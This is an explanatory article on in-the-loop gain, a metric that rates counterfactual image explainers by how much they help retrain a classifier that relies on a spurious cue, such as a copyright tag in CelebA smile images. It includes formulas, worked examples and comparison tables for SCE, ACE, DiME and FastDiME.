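# In-the-Loop Gain: Testing Counterfactual Explanations by Whether They Help Repair a Model

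## What is a counterfactual explanation, and how could one help to fix a model?

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input to a machine-learning model would have to differ for the model to reach another decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that people should receive one whenever a computer makes a decision about them. In their example, a bank turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that she would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. Everything else is held constant, and ideally the values that differ should change as little as possible, which philosophers would call moving to the "closest possible world". The applicant learns only which facts outside the model the decision depended on, so she does not need to understand its inner workings, which may involve millions of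 variables.

For a photograph, the explanation is an altered copy that the classifier (the model that sorts images into classes) puts in a different class. A method called an explainer makes the copy, and a person compares it with the original. Researchers have mostly judged explainers for images by how realistic the altered picture is and how little of it has changed. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, added a score called in-the-loop gain, which measures whether the explanations help to repair a faulty model. It is the share of the model's errors that disappear after a round of correction. Nearly all known uses of the score come from their research group in Berlin and concern image classifiers.

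### A classifier that depends on a copyright tag

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built a model with a known fault. They used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 facial attributes, and trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. They pasted a copyright tag into the lower right corner of every photograph, with an opacity anywhere from invisible to solid. Then they drew a sample of 1,000 images in which the tag's opacity was correlated with smiling. In this sample, 98% of the smiling faces had a bold tag (more than half opaque), and 98% of the unsmiling faces had a faint one.

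They trained the classifier on 800 of these images and used the other 200, the validation set, to pick its best version. It classified 94.0% of the validation set correctly, but only 51.3% of a large test set in which tag and smile were unrelated, which is barely better than guessing.

The link between tag and smile in the sample is a spurious correlation, because they occur together in the data but the tag does not cause the smile. The tag is the confounder, the feature that happens to go with the class. A model that scores well on its own data by relying on a confounder is called a Clever Hans model, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Data are called poisoned if they contain the spurious correlation and unpoisoned once it has been removed. The validation set in this experiment was poisoned in the same way as the training set,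 so the routine accuracy check on held-out images did not reveal the problem.

The tag is artificial, but it imitates a documented case in which a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Delzer and Bender also cite a pneumonia detector that depended on markers specific to the hospital where the X-ray was taken, and cancer classifiers that depended on how a laboratory had stained its tissue samples. Neural networks tend to use the simplest feature that separates the classes, and a tag with a fixed shape and position is simpler than a mouth.

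Two classes and two kinds of tag make four groups of images. The counts below follow from Delzer and Bender's design. The last column gives the hypothetical accuracy of a classifier that responded only to the tag.

| Group | Share of poisoned data | Training images | Unpoisoned test images | Accuracy if only the tag counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, bold tag | 49% | 392 | 4,850 | 100% |
| Smiling, faint tag | 1% | 8 | 4,850 | 0% |
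| Not smiling, bold tag | 1% | 8 | 4,850 | 0% |
| Not smiling, faint tag | 49% | 392 | 4,850 | 100% |

Such a classifier would be right on 98% of poisoned images, because nearly all of them belong to the first and last groups. Average group accuracy exposes it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, define this measure as the plain mean of the accuracies in the four groups, whatever their size:

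average group accuracy = (Acc₁ + Acc₂ + Acc₃ + Acc₄) / 4

The hypothetical classifier has an average group accuracy of 50%. The real one had 51.3%, with 7.3% in its worst group. The test set has four groups of equal size, so average group accuracy equals ordinary accuracy there. The validation set had only two images from each of the small groups, and the classifier's average group accuracy of 48.0% is possible only if it got all four wrong. Those four mistakes lowered ordinary validation accuracy by just two percentage points.

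A developer could therefore catch the fault by computing average group accuracy, but only after someone has identified the confounder and labelled the images for it. In practice, people often do not know what the confounder is, or that one exists.

### What the counterfactual reveals

Suppose a photograph of a smiling woman has a bold tag, and a classifier correctly labels the photograph "smiling". An explainer looks for a similar image that the same classifier labels "not smiling". In the image it finds, the tag has faded but the mouth is unchanged. Anyone comparing the two images can see that the decision depended on the tag, even if they hadn't suspected it.

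More common explanation methods produce a heatmap, a picture that highlights the pixels that most influenced the decision. A heatmap can point to the corner with the tag. But Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* that it doesn't show whether the classifier was responding to the tag's presence or to how opaque the tag is. With a confounder that covers the whole image, such as a colour cast, the heatmap lights up everywhere and a person can conclude very little from it.

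The same paper describes the practical case that led the group to counterfactuals. An industrial partner wanted to count ovarian follicles in rat tissue as part of tests for toxic chemicals. Pathologists tell a primordial follicle from a growing one by its layers of granulosa cells. Heatmaps for a well-performing model gave no sign that it relied on those layers, or of what it relied on instead. The counterfactuals made the follicles larger or smaller, which suggested that size was the cue. Growing follicles are usually bigger, but size does not define them. The comparison is not exact, because the heatmaps explained the partner's original detection model, while the counterfactuals explained a second classifier that the researchers had trained on masked images of single follicles.

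### How an explainer searches for a counterfactual

Most explainers for images solve some version of one optimisation problem. Bender and colleagues write it, in the paper that introduced the gain, essentially as follows:

minimise d(x, x̃) over all images x̃, subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M

Here x is the original photograph and x̃ the altered one. The function f is the classifier's score, positive for "smiling" and negative for "not smiling", so the condition f(x̃) < 0 requires the decision to flip. The distance d(x, x̃) measures how much has changed. M, the data manifold, is the set of images that could pass for real photographs. The explainer should therefore find the smallest change that flips the decision and keeps the image realistic.

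The condition on M is hard to enforce, but the search fails without it. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels is made up of 49,152 numbers, and almost all combinations of them look like static. The traditional search works directly on these numbers. It calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the classifier's score, shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that moves the score towards the opposite decision, and repeats this until the decision flips. This often happens long before a person could notice any difference. The result is an adversarial example, an image that flips the classifier's decision through a change that people either cannot see or see as random noise. The woman still smiles and the tag is still bold, but the classifier now outputs "not smiling", and a developer who studies the picture learns nothing about how the classifier uses tags or mouths.

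Explainers therefore use a generative model, a second network trained to produce realistic images. In the version Bender and colleagues used in 2023, this network turns a list of hidden numbers into a picture, and the explainer adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. Each step then leads from one plausible photograph towards another. The explainer can no longer easily change the model's prediction by adding scattered noise, and the remaining changes are ones a person can recognise, such as a fainter tag or a straighter mouth. More recent explainers mostly use diffusion models, networks that turn noisy images into clean ones, and filter each proposed change through the cleaning process.

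A generative model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Bender and colleagues point out that classifiers also have small local irregularities among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change is good at finding them. The resulting image may look natural and flip the decision, but for a reason that doesn't affect how the classifier labels other photographs.

### True and false counterfactuals

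The faded tag is what the Berlin group calls a false counterfactual. It flips the model's prediction without changing the feature that defines the class, which here is the mouth. A true counterfactual changes that feature, so the woman in the altered picture is no longer smiling. For the follicles, a true counterfactual adds or removes granulosa cells, while a false one changes the follicle's size.

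A counterfactual is "false" if the altered image still belongs to its old class, even though the classifier's output has changed. This does not mean that the explainer has failed, because the image may accurately show what the classifier depends on. False counterfactuals are therefore the valuable ones for a developer looking for faults. Wachter and colleagues' definition already allowed for this. They wrote that a counterfactual describes the beliefs of whoever makes the decision, and that those beliefs need not match reality. For example, somebody may trust a person because she is a Capricorn, and would not trust her otherwise.

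Counterfactual explanations can also be used as training data. Only eight of the 800 training images show a smiling face with a faint tag. A person can see that the woman in the altered photograph is still smiling and add the photograph to the training set with the label "smiling". Each such picture weakens the correlation between tag and smile, and with enough of them a retrained classifier has to rely on a better feature than the tag. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the procedure behind in-the-loop gain, repeats this cycle of explaining, judging and retraining.

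Bender and colleagues show images from before and after such a repair. In the smile task, the explainer altered the copyright tag before the repair and the facial expression after it. In the follicle task, it switched from altering size to altering granulosa cells. These are selected examples, so they illustrate the intended effect but do not measure how often it occurs.

### Two meanings of "actionable"

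Papers on counterfactual explanations regularly praise them as actionable, and they mean two different things by it.

Often the person who acts on the explanation is the person the decision is about. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes the goal as concrete steps a consumer might take to get a different outcome in future. Computer scientists call this recourse. The loan applicant with £30,000, for example, can look for a better-paid job. An explanation meant for recourse has to name something the person can change, so methods designed for it try to avoid features that nobody can alter.

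In the other meaning, a developer acts by repairing the model. Bender and colleagues use the word this way when they call counterfactuals "inherently actionable", because once a person has judged them, they supply new training data to counter the model's reliance on spurious correlations. The change a counterfactual makes does not need to be one that anyone could carry out in real life. One of their classifiers sorts faces into blond and not blond, and some of its counterfactuals change the face's male or female features instead of the hair. These are useless as advice to the person in the photograph, but they show a developer that those features are a confounder.

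The copyright tag also shows how recourse differs from repair. Someone who wanted the classifier to label her unsmiling portrait "smiling" could paste a bold tag into the corner, and it would probably work. The explanation would have given her recourse, but the classifier would still have the fault. In-the-loop gain measures only usefulness for repair, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the explainer would help a loan applicant.

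### Why flipping, closeness and realism are not enough

Three checks are common for image explainers: how often the altered image flips the decision, how small the change is, and how realistic the result looks. An adversarial example can pass all three. It is built to flip the classifier's decision, the change is tiny, and the result looks realistic because it is nearly identical to a real photograph. But the developer learns nothing about the tag from it. A clumsy image in which the tag has become a grey smear would do badly on realism but would still help the developer find the fault immediately. Bender and colleagues make this point when they distinguish explanation from image editing, where the only purpose is a good-looking picture.

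A larger change can be more helpful than the smallest one that flips the decision. If a face is already halfway between smiling and serious, a faint adjustment to scattered pixels may be enough to flip it, but a person will understand the explanation better if the mouth changes clearly and everything else stays the same. Repair is another reason to go beyond the minimum. In their 2023 experiments, Bender and colleagues continued the search past the point where the decision flipped, until the classifier gave the new class a confidence of 0.8, because new training images that lie on the boundary between two classes do little to move it.

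These checks are also weak outside of images. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and found that researchers had tested only 21% of them with users. The rest relied on computed proxies such as distance, and the survey found no user study that established which distance measure, if any, matches what people experience as close. For example, a house with 2.312 rooms is numerically very close to a house with two, but it makes no sense as an explanation of the house's price. There was also little evidence for the preference for changing as few features as possible. In the first direct tests, by a group at the University of Ulm, people rated explanations that changed two or three features well above those that changed one.

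## How is in-the-loop gain computed?

To compute the gain, a researcher measures a faulty classifier's accuracy on unpoisoned test images, repairs the classifier using the explainer under test, and measures the accuracy again. The repair procedure is Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Bender and colleagues published in 2023 to fix Clever Hans models. Bender and colleagues introduced the gain in June 2025, when they used CFKD to compare explainers.

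### One round of the loop

CFKD needs a trained classifier (the student), an explainer, a set of labelled images, and a teacher to judge the counterfactuals. One round with the smile classifier and its copyright tag goes as follows.

1. Take an image from the dataset, such as a smiling woman with a bold tag, and choose the other class, "not smiling", as the target.
2. Let the explainer alter the image until the student puts it in the target class. Here the tag fades and the mouth stays the same.
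3. Ask the teacher whether the feature that defines the class has changed. The woman is still smiling, so this is a false counterfactual.
4. Give the altered image its original label, "smiling", and add it to the training data.
5. After going through all the images, retrain the student on the old and new ones together.
6. Start again with the retrained student, whose counterfactuals may now show a different fault.

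The fourth step repairs the student. If each of the 392 smiling faces with a bold tag in Delzer and Bender's training set yielded one false counterfactual, the number of smiling faces with a faint tag would grow from eight to 400, and the tag would no longer help the student to recognise a smile.

Ordinary data augmentation also adds altered images, for example by cropping pictures or shifting their colours, but it makes the same changes whatever the model has learned. In CFKD, the student's decisions determine what the explainer changes. CFKD can even add images to a group that has none. Delzer and Bender point out that the rival repair methods they tested cannot do this, because those methods need at least some real examples in which the usual link between the confounder and the class does not hold.

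### Which counterfactuals enter the training data

In most experiments the teacher is an oracle, a second network that researchers have trained on unpoisoned data. Bender and colleagues stated its rule formally in October 2025. Let f_S be the student, f_O the oracle and x̃ the counterfactual:

- if f_O(x̃) = f_S(x̃), discard x̃
- otherwise, add x̃ to the training data with its original label

The counterfactual has flipped the student's decision, so f_S(x̃) is the target class. If the oracle also outputs "not smiling", the mouth has presumably changed and the counterfactual is true. If the oracle still outputs "smiling", the student has responded to something else. The oracle needs no information about tags, because the test only compares its output on the altered image with the student's.

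This rule also lets adversarial examples through. Such an image flips the student's prediction, but a separately trained oracle will usually still output "smiling", so the image counts as a false counterfactual and joins the training data. Its tag is as bold as before, so it does not weaken the link between tag and smile. The image may still help. Delzer and Bender argue that any image on which student and teacher disagree comes from a region where the student makes mistakes, and that more training data from that region should help.

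The published versions of CFKD differ in how they treat true counterfactuals. In the 2023 algorithm, Bender and colleagues added both true and false counterfactuals, giving the true ones the label of the target class and keeping the original label for the false ones. In the text of the October 2025 paper, they still describe adding both, but their pseudocode adds only the false ones, which agrees with the oracle's rule.

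Two papers from 2026 choose to discard true counterfactuals. Bender and Morik (2026) do so in the pseudocode of *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, and Delzer and Bender explain why. When the student depends on the tag alone, straightening the mouth will not change its decision, so any counterfactual that flips the decision must alter the tag. If the counterfactual is also true, the mouth has changed as well, and a smiling face with a bold tag has become an unsmiling face with a faint one. The training data already contain 392 such faces, and adding more would only strengthen the spurious correlation.

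The argument is weaker once the repair has begun to work. If the student has learned to rely on the mouth, its prediction will flip when only the mouth changes. The resulting image shows an unsmiling face with a bold tag, one of the rare combinations. Discarding it loses a potentially useful image, although the student already classifies it correctly.

Some researchers still add both kinds of counterfactual. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, applied CFKD to datasets where one class is much rarer than the other, and added every counterfactual with whatever label the oracle gave it. Two researchers can therefore both report running CFKD even though they trained their students on different sets of images.

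### Other kinds of teacher

An oracle is a research tool. Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that it makes no sense in a real application, because anyone with the unpoisoned data needed to train it should train the model itself on that data. They and later researchers describe several alternatives.

**A human teacher** sees the original and the counterfactual side by side in a web interface and clicks one of two buttons. The teacher needs to know the subject, such as how to tell two kinds of follicle apart, but doesn't need training in data science. This is slow, since 4,000 counterfactuals would take about eleven hours at an assumed ten seconds per pair.

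**A cluster-based teacher** is an expert who judges many counterfactuals at once. The software calculates how each counterfactual differs from its original in the generative model's hidden numbers, and plots these differences as points on a two-dimensional map, where similar changes should appear close together. The expert draws a box around each cluster that shows an invalid strategy, such as fading the tag, and the software labels every counterfactual inside a box as false and the rest as true. This saves work if the map separates the strategies cleanly. If one cluster mixes faded tags with altered mouths, the expert's box will mislabel some of them.

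**A mask-based teacher** is a rule that uses a map of where the class-defining feature lies. In the October 2025 version, Bender and colleagues give each pixel of the map a value M of +1 if it belongs to that feature and −1 if it doesn't. The rule multiplies the size of the change at every pixel by M and adds up the results:

score = Σ M · |x − x̃|

For the smile task, the mouth would have the value +1 and everything else −1. If an explainer changed the tag by a total of 30 units and the mouth by 5, the score would be 5 − 30 = −25. The score is negative because most of the change happened outside the mouth, so the counterfactual is false. The rule needs a feature with a known location, so it would help little with a colour cast, which covers the same pixels as the tissue it discolours.

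**A pre-clustered teacher** reduces the labelling further. Bender and Morik split the internal representation of a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad range of images, into separate components. Their explainer changes one component at a time. A person judges once what each component stands for, and that judgement applies to every counterfactual that changes that component. With 10 components, five classifiers to repair and 100 counterfactuals per component, a human teacher would make 5,000 judgements, while the pre-clustered teacher requires only 10.

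Bender and colleagues also included a random teacher, which accepts or rejects each counterfactual by chance, as a control to check that the judgements matter.

### Why simulate a user?

In-the-loop gain uses the oracle because the metric is meant to replace a study with human participants. Bender and colleagues describe the set-up as two interacting agents, an explainer and a simulated user. The simulated user has the oracle's knowledge, receives the counterfactuals and proposes changes to the training data.

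The first is reproducibility. Human participants vary in skill and get tired, and a second group may judge the same images differently. An oracle with fixed weights always gives the same answers, so another laboratory can rerun the whole evaluation. Not having to pay participants also makes it affordable to compare several explainers on several datasets.

Their other argument is that a study based on ratings can favour the explainer that confirms people's expectations. Suppose participants rate two explanations of the smile classifier, one showing the mouth straightening and the other showing the tag fading. They may well prefer the first, because most people expect a smile detector to respond to mouths, although the second shows what this classifier does. In CFKD, the oracle discards the picture with the altered mouth, while the picture with the faded tag goes into the training data and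 can improve the student. Bender and colleagues conclude that measuring performance ranks explanations that help to improve the model above those that a user "merely expects".

This is a good reason to prefer a measured outcome to an opinion. Researchers could also let real people judge the counterfactuals and then measure the retrained model, so it is not by itself a reason to simulate the user. Simulation costs less and is easier to reproduce, but using it assumes that the oracle's judgements resemble those of a competent person.

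### The formula

Let Acc be the share of unpoisoned test images that the student classifies correctly, and Err = 1 − Acc the share it gets wrong. Bender and colleagues define:

gain = (Acc_after − Acc_before) / Err_before

Every percentage point of accuracy that the student wins is a point of error that it loses, so the numerator equals Err_before − Err_after. This gives an equivalent form:

gain = (Err_before − Err_after) / Err_before = 1 − Err_after / Err_before

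The gain is the relative reduction in the student's error. A score of 0% means the student makes as many mistakes as before, 50% means half as many, and 100% means none.

Here is a made-up example with the four groups from the smile task, assuming 100 test images in each.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, bold tag | 98% | 90% | 2 | 10 |
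| Smiling, faint tag | 10% | 70% | 90 | 30 |
| Not smiling, bold tag | 10% | 70% | 90 | 30 |
| Not smiling, faint tag | 98% | 90% | 2 | 10 |
| All | 54% | 80% | 184 | 80 |

Suppose a repair raises a model's accuracy from 54% to 80%. The gain is the 26-point rise divided by the initial error of 46%, or 57%. In a similar real case, Delzer and Bender repaired their tag classifier from 51.3% to 79.6%, which works out to a gain of 58%.

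In this example, errors in the two large groups rose from 4 to 20, while errors in the two small groups fell from 180 to 60. A repair could plausibly increase errors in the large groups, because the tag previously gave the student the right answer on almost every image in them. The gain is a net figure, so it doesn't show whether some groups got worse while others improved. A hospital that mostly sees patients from one of the large groups might reasonably prefer the unrepaired model.

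An average can also hide harm to a group that the model already classified poorly. One of Delzer and Bender's tasks was to detect breast cancer metastases in microscope images from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. In the version where only one of the four groups was rare, CFKD left the average group accuracy at 75.4%, so the gain was zero, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

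### What the denominator does

Dividing by the initial error means that the same improvement in accuracy can produce very different scores.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | +10 | 20% |
| 85% | 95% | +10 | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | +25 | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | +5 | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | −10 | −20% |
| 90% | 80% | −10 | −100% |

Bender and Morik justify the division as an allowance for baselines of different difficulty. This is sensible, since a student that starts at 85% can improve by at most 15 points, and improving by ten is an achievement. But the division makes gains hard to compare between students. An explainer that scores 67% on one dataset and 20% on another may have corrected the same number of images in both.

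Retraining a network twice rarely gives exactly the same accuracy, and the division also magnifies this random variation. If accuracy varies by one point, the gain varies by two points for a student that started at 50% and by ten points for one that started at 90%.

A negative gain means the student makes more mistakes after the loop than before it. This can happen if the explainer supplies distorted images that teach the student something irrelevant, if the teacher attaches wrong labels, or if retraining fits the new images too closely. Bender and colleagues report a few slightly negative scores, the lowest being −3.8%. Gain cannot exceed 100%, but it can fall far below −100% if the student was nearly perfect before the loop.

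### The oracle's ceiling

The formula uses perfect accuracy as the goal, but the oracle that guides the repair is not perfect. For their 2023 experiments, Bender and colleagues trained an oracle to tell blond from non-blond people, and it reached 91% accuracy on the test set. They suspected that the data caused the errors, since some people in the photographs are bald or wear a hat.

If the student can at best match its oracle, this limits the gain:

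highest possible gain = (Acc_oracle − Acc_before) / Err_before

A student that starts at 50% can then reach a gain of (91 − 50)/50 = 82%, while one that starts at 85% can reach only (91 − 85)/15 = 40%. A score of 40% could therefore be the maximum possible in one experiment and about half the maximum in another. Readers can tell which if the report gives the oracle's accuracy.

The limit isn't strict, because the student also learns from the original images, whose labels don't come from the oracle, so it could in principle outperform the oracle. Bender and colleagues also argue that CFKD tolerates occasional wrong judgements about as well as ordinary training tolerates wrong labels. However, the oracle may be less accurate in this role than its test accuracy suggests, because it was tested on real photographs but has to judge artificial ones.

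### Which accuracy?

The original definition uses plain accuracy on unpoisoned test data. Bender and Morik replace it with average group accuracy (AGA):

gain = (AGA_after − AGA_before) / (1 − AGA_before) × 100

The two definitions give the same gain on a test set with four groups of equal size, as in Bender and Morik's test sets of 1,000 images. On other test sets, the difference can be very large. On poisoned data, where the two large groups make up 98% of the images, the repair from the worked example lowers plain accuracy from 96.2% to 89.6%, a gain of −177%. But it raises average group accuracy from 54% to 80%, a gain of 57%. A gain based on plain accuracy is therefore informative only if the test set is unpoisoned, while a gain based on average group accuracy requires a confounder label for every test image.

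### Settings that affect the score

The gain depends on the whole loop, not only the explainer, and the published versions of CFKD differ in several other parts of the loop.

| Version | Added to the training data | Counterfactuals | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues, 2023 | True and false | 500 per round for faces | Up to 5, or 12 at the strongest correlation |
| Bender and colleagues, October 2025 | False only in the pseudocode, both in the text | From a dataset of 1,000 images in the main comparison | Several in the algorithm, one in the comparison of teachers |
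| Hackstein and Bender | True and false, with the oracle's label | For 1,000 images | 1 |
| Bender and Morik | False only | Settings taken from October 2025 | Settings taken from October 2025 |
| Delzer and Bender | False only | Four for each training and validation image | 1 |

**Number of counterfactuals.** Too few counterfactuals will leave the spurious correlation in place, but too many could reverse it. If all four attempts on each of the 392 smiling faces with a bold tag gave a false counterfactual, the training data would contain 1,576 smiling faces with a faint tag, four times as many as with a bold one. The student could then learn that a faint tag means a smile. In practice, there are probably fewer false counterfactuals. Delzer and Bender used the Berlin group's smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), which must change something different at each attempt on the same image. Bender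 and Morik note that SCE has difficulty finding more than two counterfactuals per image.

A second round can uncover a fault that the first missed or finish a partial repair. Delzer and Bender stopped after one because, in their view, further rounds add little and generating the counterfactuals already takes more computation than any other part of the methods they tested. Several rounds would help an explainer that reveals one confounder at a time, but would be unnecessary for one that reveals everything at once.

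**Retraining.** Delzer and Bender retrained only the last layer of the network, for up to 20 passes through the data. This layer weighs the features that earlier layers extract from the image. Retraining it can shift weight from the tag to the mouth if the earlier layers already respond to mouths, but it can't create a feature that they never learned. The same counterfactuals might therefore produce a higher gain if the researchers retrained the whole network or trained a new one from scratch.

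Readers need to know the oracle's accuracy and what data it was trained on. An oracle that has learned the student's confounder would agree with the student about the faded tag and discard the images that the repair needs. Delzer and Bender used a version of each dataset with groups of equal size. Hackstein and Bender used what they call "well-conditioned" datasets, which lack the imbalance they were studying.

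**The stopping rule** determines which version of the retrained student counts as the result. Because the validation images are usually poisoned too, the group's papers mostly use the version with the highest feedback accuracy, which is the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true.

The explainer has its own settings, such as how far to continue past the point where the student's decision flips, and its generative model also needs training data. Delzer and Bender trained theirs on the same poisoned images as the student, so only the oracle in their loop had access to unpoisoned data. Broader training data would have included more faces with the rare combinations of smile and tag, and might have led to better counterfactuals without any improvement in the search.

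Bender and colleagues, who introduced the gain, describe the loop in a single paragraph and do not list the number of counterfactuals, the number of rounds or the retraining settings behind their scores. Bender and Morik are more explicit about how they kept the comparison fair. They ran CFKD with the same settings for every explainer and did not tune them further. This prevents researchers from favouring one explainer through extra tuning, but the settings can still suit some explainers better than others, especially since they were first chosen for experiments with SCE.

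## Which explainers score well, and do the rankings repeat?

Bender and colleagues introduced in-the-loop gain and their own explainer, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), in the same paper. SCE had a higher gain than three older explainers, ACE, DiME and FastDiME, in every test. The Berlin group has since published three more comparisons of the same four explainers. SCE came first each time, but the size of its lead varied and the order of the other three changed repeatedly.

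### How the four explainers work

All four follow the gradient to change the image in the direction that moves the classifier's score towards the target class, and use a diffusion model to keep the image realistic. They differ in how they use the classifier in the cleaning process and how they restrict the changes.

DiME adds noise to the photograph once, then removes it step by step while steering the image towards the target class. The classifier used for steering has not learned to classify noisy images, so at every step DiME runs the rest of the cleaning process to get a clean preview. According to *MaskDiME* (2026), which presents a later variant, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of steps. With 50 steps, the previews would take roughly 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 cleaning operations.

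FastDiME estimates the clean image with a single formula instead, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of steps. It also compares the altered image with the original pixel by pixel and confines the changes to a mask of the areas that differ.

ACE repeats a shorter cycle. It adds a fixed amount of noise to the current image, removes the noise, calculates the classifier's gradient through the removal step, and changes the image slightly. Removing the noise also tends to remove changes that resemble it, which suppresses many adversarial changes. A penalty keeps the total change small. After the search, a procedure called RePaint restores the original pixels in parts of the image that did not need to change.

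SCE is closest to ACE but adds three mechanisms.

The first is a smoothed copy of the classifier, a second network that SCE trains to reproduce the classifier's outputs on blended or perturbed images. The copy behaves like the classifier overall but has fewer of the small irregularities that lead to adversarial examples. SCE follows the copy's gradient and stops once the original classifier's score crosses the chosen threshold.

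SCE also restores pixels with RePaint after every step, so whatever flips the decision remains after the restoration. ACE restores pixels at the end, which may undo part of what made the counterfactual work.

Finally, SCE forces its counterfactuals to differ. If the first counterfactual for a photograph fades the copyright tag, SCE locks that change, and the second has to alter something else, such as the mouth. The older explainers can only start again with different random numbers, which may produce the same change. The lock works by blocking areas of the image, so, as Bender and Morik observe, SCE can only separate features that do not overlap. A colour cast covers the whole image, so once SCE has changed it, no area is left for a second counterfactual.

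### Scores for the counterfactuals themselves

Bender and colleagues also report five scores that they calculate from the counterfactuals without repairing the model. Three of their formulas compare features instead of pixels. For faces, the features are 40 attributes, such as hair colour, that a separate network estimates. Δ is the list of changes in these features between the original and the counterfactual.

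| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | images whose decision flipped / images attempted |
| Non-adversarial rate | flips that also work on a retrained copy / all flips |
| Dominant rate | how often counterfactuals change the dominant feature / how often that feature dominates the classifier's decisions |
| Sparsity | 1 − average change / largest change, leaving the largest out of the average |
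| Diversity | 1 − cosine similarity of Δ₁ and Δ₂, for two counterfactuals of one image |

To calculate the non-adversarial rate, the researchers train a new network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and test whether the counterfactual flips the new network's prediction too. An adversarial change, which exploits the exact weights of one network, will usually fail on another. SCE probably has an advantage on this measure because it searches for its counterfactuals on an imitation of the classifier.

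The dominant rate applies to data with two competing features, such as the tag and the smile. Suppose the tag dominates 90% of the classifier's decisions but only 45% of the counterfactuals change the tag. The dominant rate is then 45/90 = 50%, so the explainer understates the tag's role. The rate can exceed 100% if the explainer overstates that role.

Sparsity is high when one feature changes and the others don't. If the largest change is 10 units and the others average 1, sparsity is 90%. Diversity is zero when two counterfactuals of the same photograph change the same features in the same proportions, and 100% when their changes are unrelated.

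An explainer can do well on some of these scores and still not help repair a model. In one of the June 2025 tests, ACE had a non-adversarial rate of 100% and a sparsity of 99.5%, the best values of any explainer in that test. But it flipped only 3.4% of the images, and its gain was zero.

### The first results

Bender and colleagues calculated gains for three datasets with a known confounder, and used two kinds of classifier on one of them.

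- **Smile with copyright tag** is the task with the tagged celebrity photographs described earlier. The researchers tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and relates them to each other.
- **Square** consists of artificial images of a small square on a plain background. The class depends on whether the square is bright or dark, and the confounder is the brightness of the background.
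- **Camelyon17** consists of microscope images of benign and malignant tissue. In the June 2025 version, all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

The table gives the gain in percent, with the flip rate in brackets.

| Task and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 37.8 (34.0) | 3.0 (88.5) | 8.25 (57.5) | **69.6** (94.0) |
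| Smile with tag, vision transformer | 16.0 (59.0) | −0.4 (90.0) | 0.2 (75.0) | **30.9** (66.5) |
| Square, ResNet-18 | 0.0 (3.4) | 9.3 (31.9) | −3.3 (24.0) | **93.4** (100.0) |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | 7.0 (56.5) | −3.8 (93.0) | 16.3 (77.5) | **22.0** (53.0) |

The flip rate predicts the gain poorly. On Camelyon17, DiME flipped 93% of the images and left the classifier slightly worse, while SCE flipped 53% and removed more than a fifth of the errors. On the smile task with the ResNet-18, ACE had the lowest flip rate and the second-highest gain.

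The other scores suggest why. On Camelyon17 they were as follows, in percent.

| Score | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 7.0 | −3.8 | 16.3 | 22.0 |
| Flip rate | 56.5 | 93.0 | 77.5 | 53.0 |
| Non-adversarial rate | 29.2 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 100.0 |
| Dominant rate | 12.8 | 2.1 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| Sparsity | 55.0 | 45.9 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
| Diversity | 18.6 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 33.6 |

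Multiplying the flip rate by the non-adversarial rate gives the share of attempts that produced a flip which also worked on the retrained copy. This share is 53% for SCE, 47% for FastDiME, 41% for DiME and 16% for ACE. DiME's position still doesn't match its rank by gain, since it had more of these flips than ACE but a lower gain. This may be because DiME rarely changed the feature that the classifier mainly relied on (its dominant rate was 2.1%), so training on its images did little to correct the classifier's use of that feature.

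Four explainers are too few to show which score matters most. SCE has the highest value on every score except the flip rate, so its gain is consistent with almost any answer.

The older explainers did poorly on Square for a different reason. Its confounder is the background, which takes up most of the image, and explainers designed to change as little as possible avoid altering large areas. Bender and colleagues designed the dataset to expose this bias. The older explainers did well on ordinary smile photographs without a tag, where the relevant feature is small. ACE flipped 99% of these, and 98% of its flips also worked on the retrained copy. The researchers calculated no gain for that task because they had not planted a confounder in it.

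### Which parts of SCE matter?

To find out which mechanisms SCE needs, Bender and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the test on Square.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| Without forced diversity | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 7.4 | 89.9 |
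| Without sparsification | 100.0 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 6.5 | 68.7 |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
| Without the smoothed copy | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |

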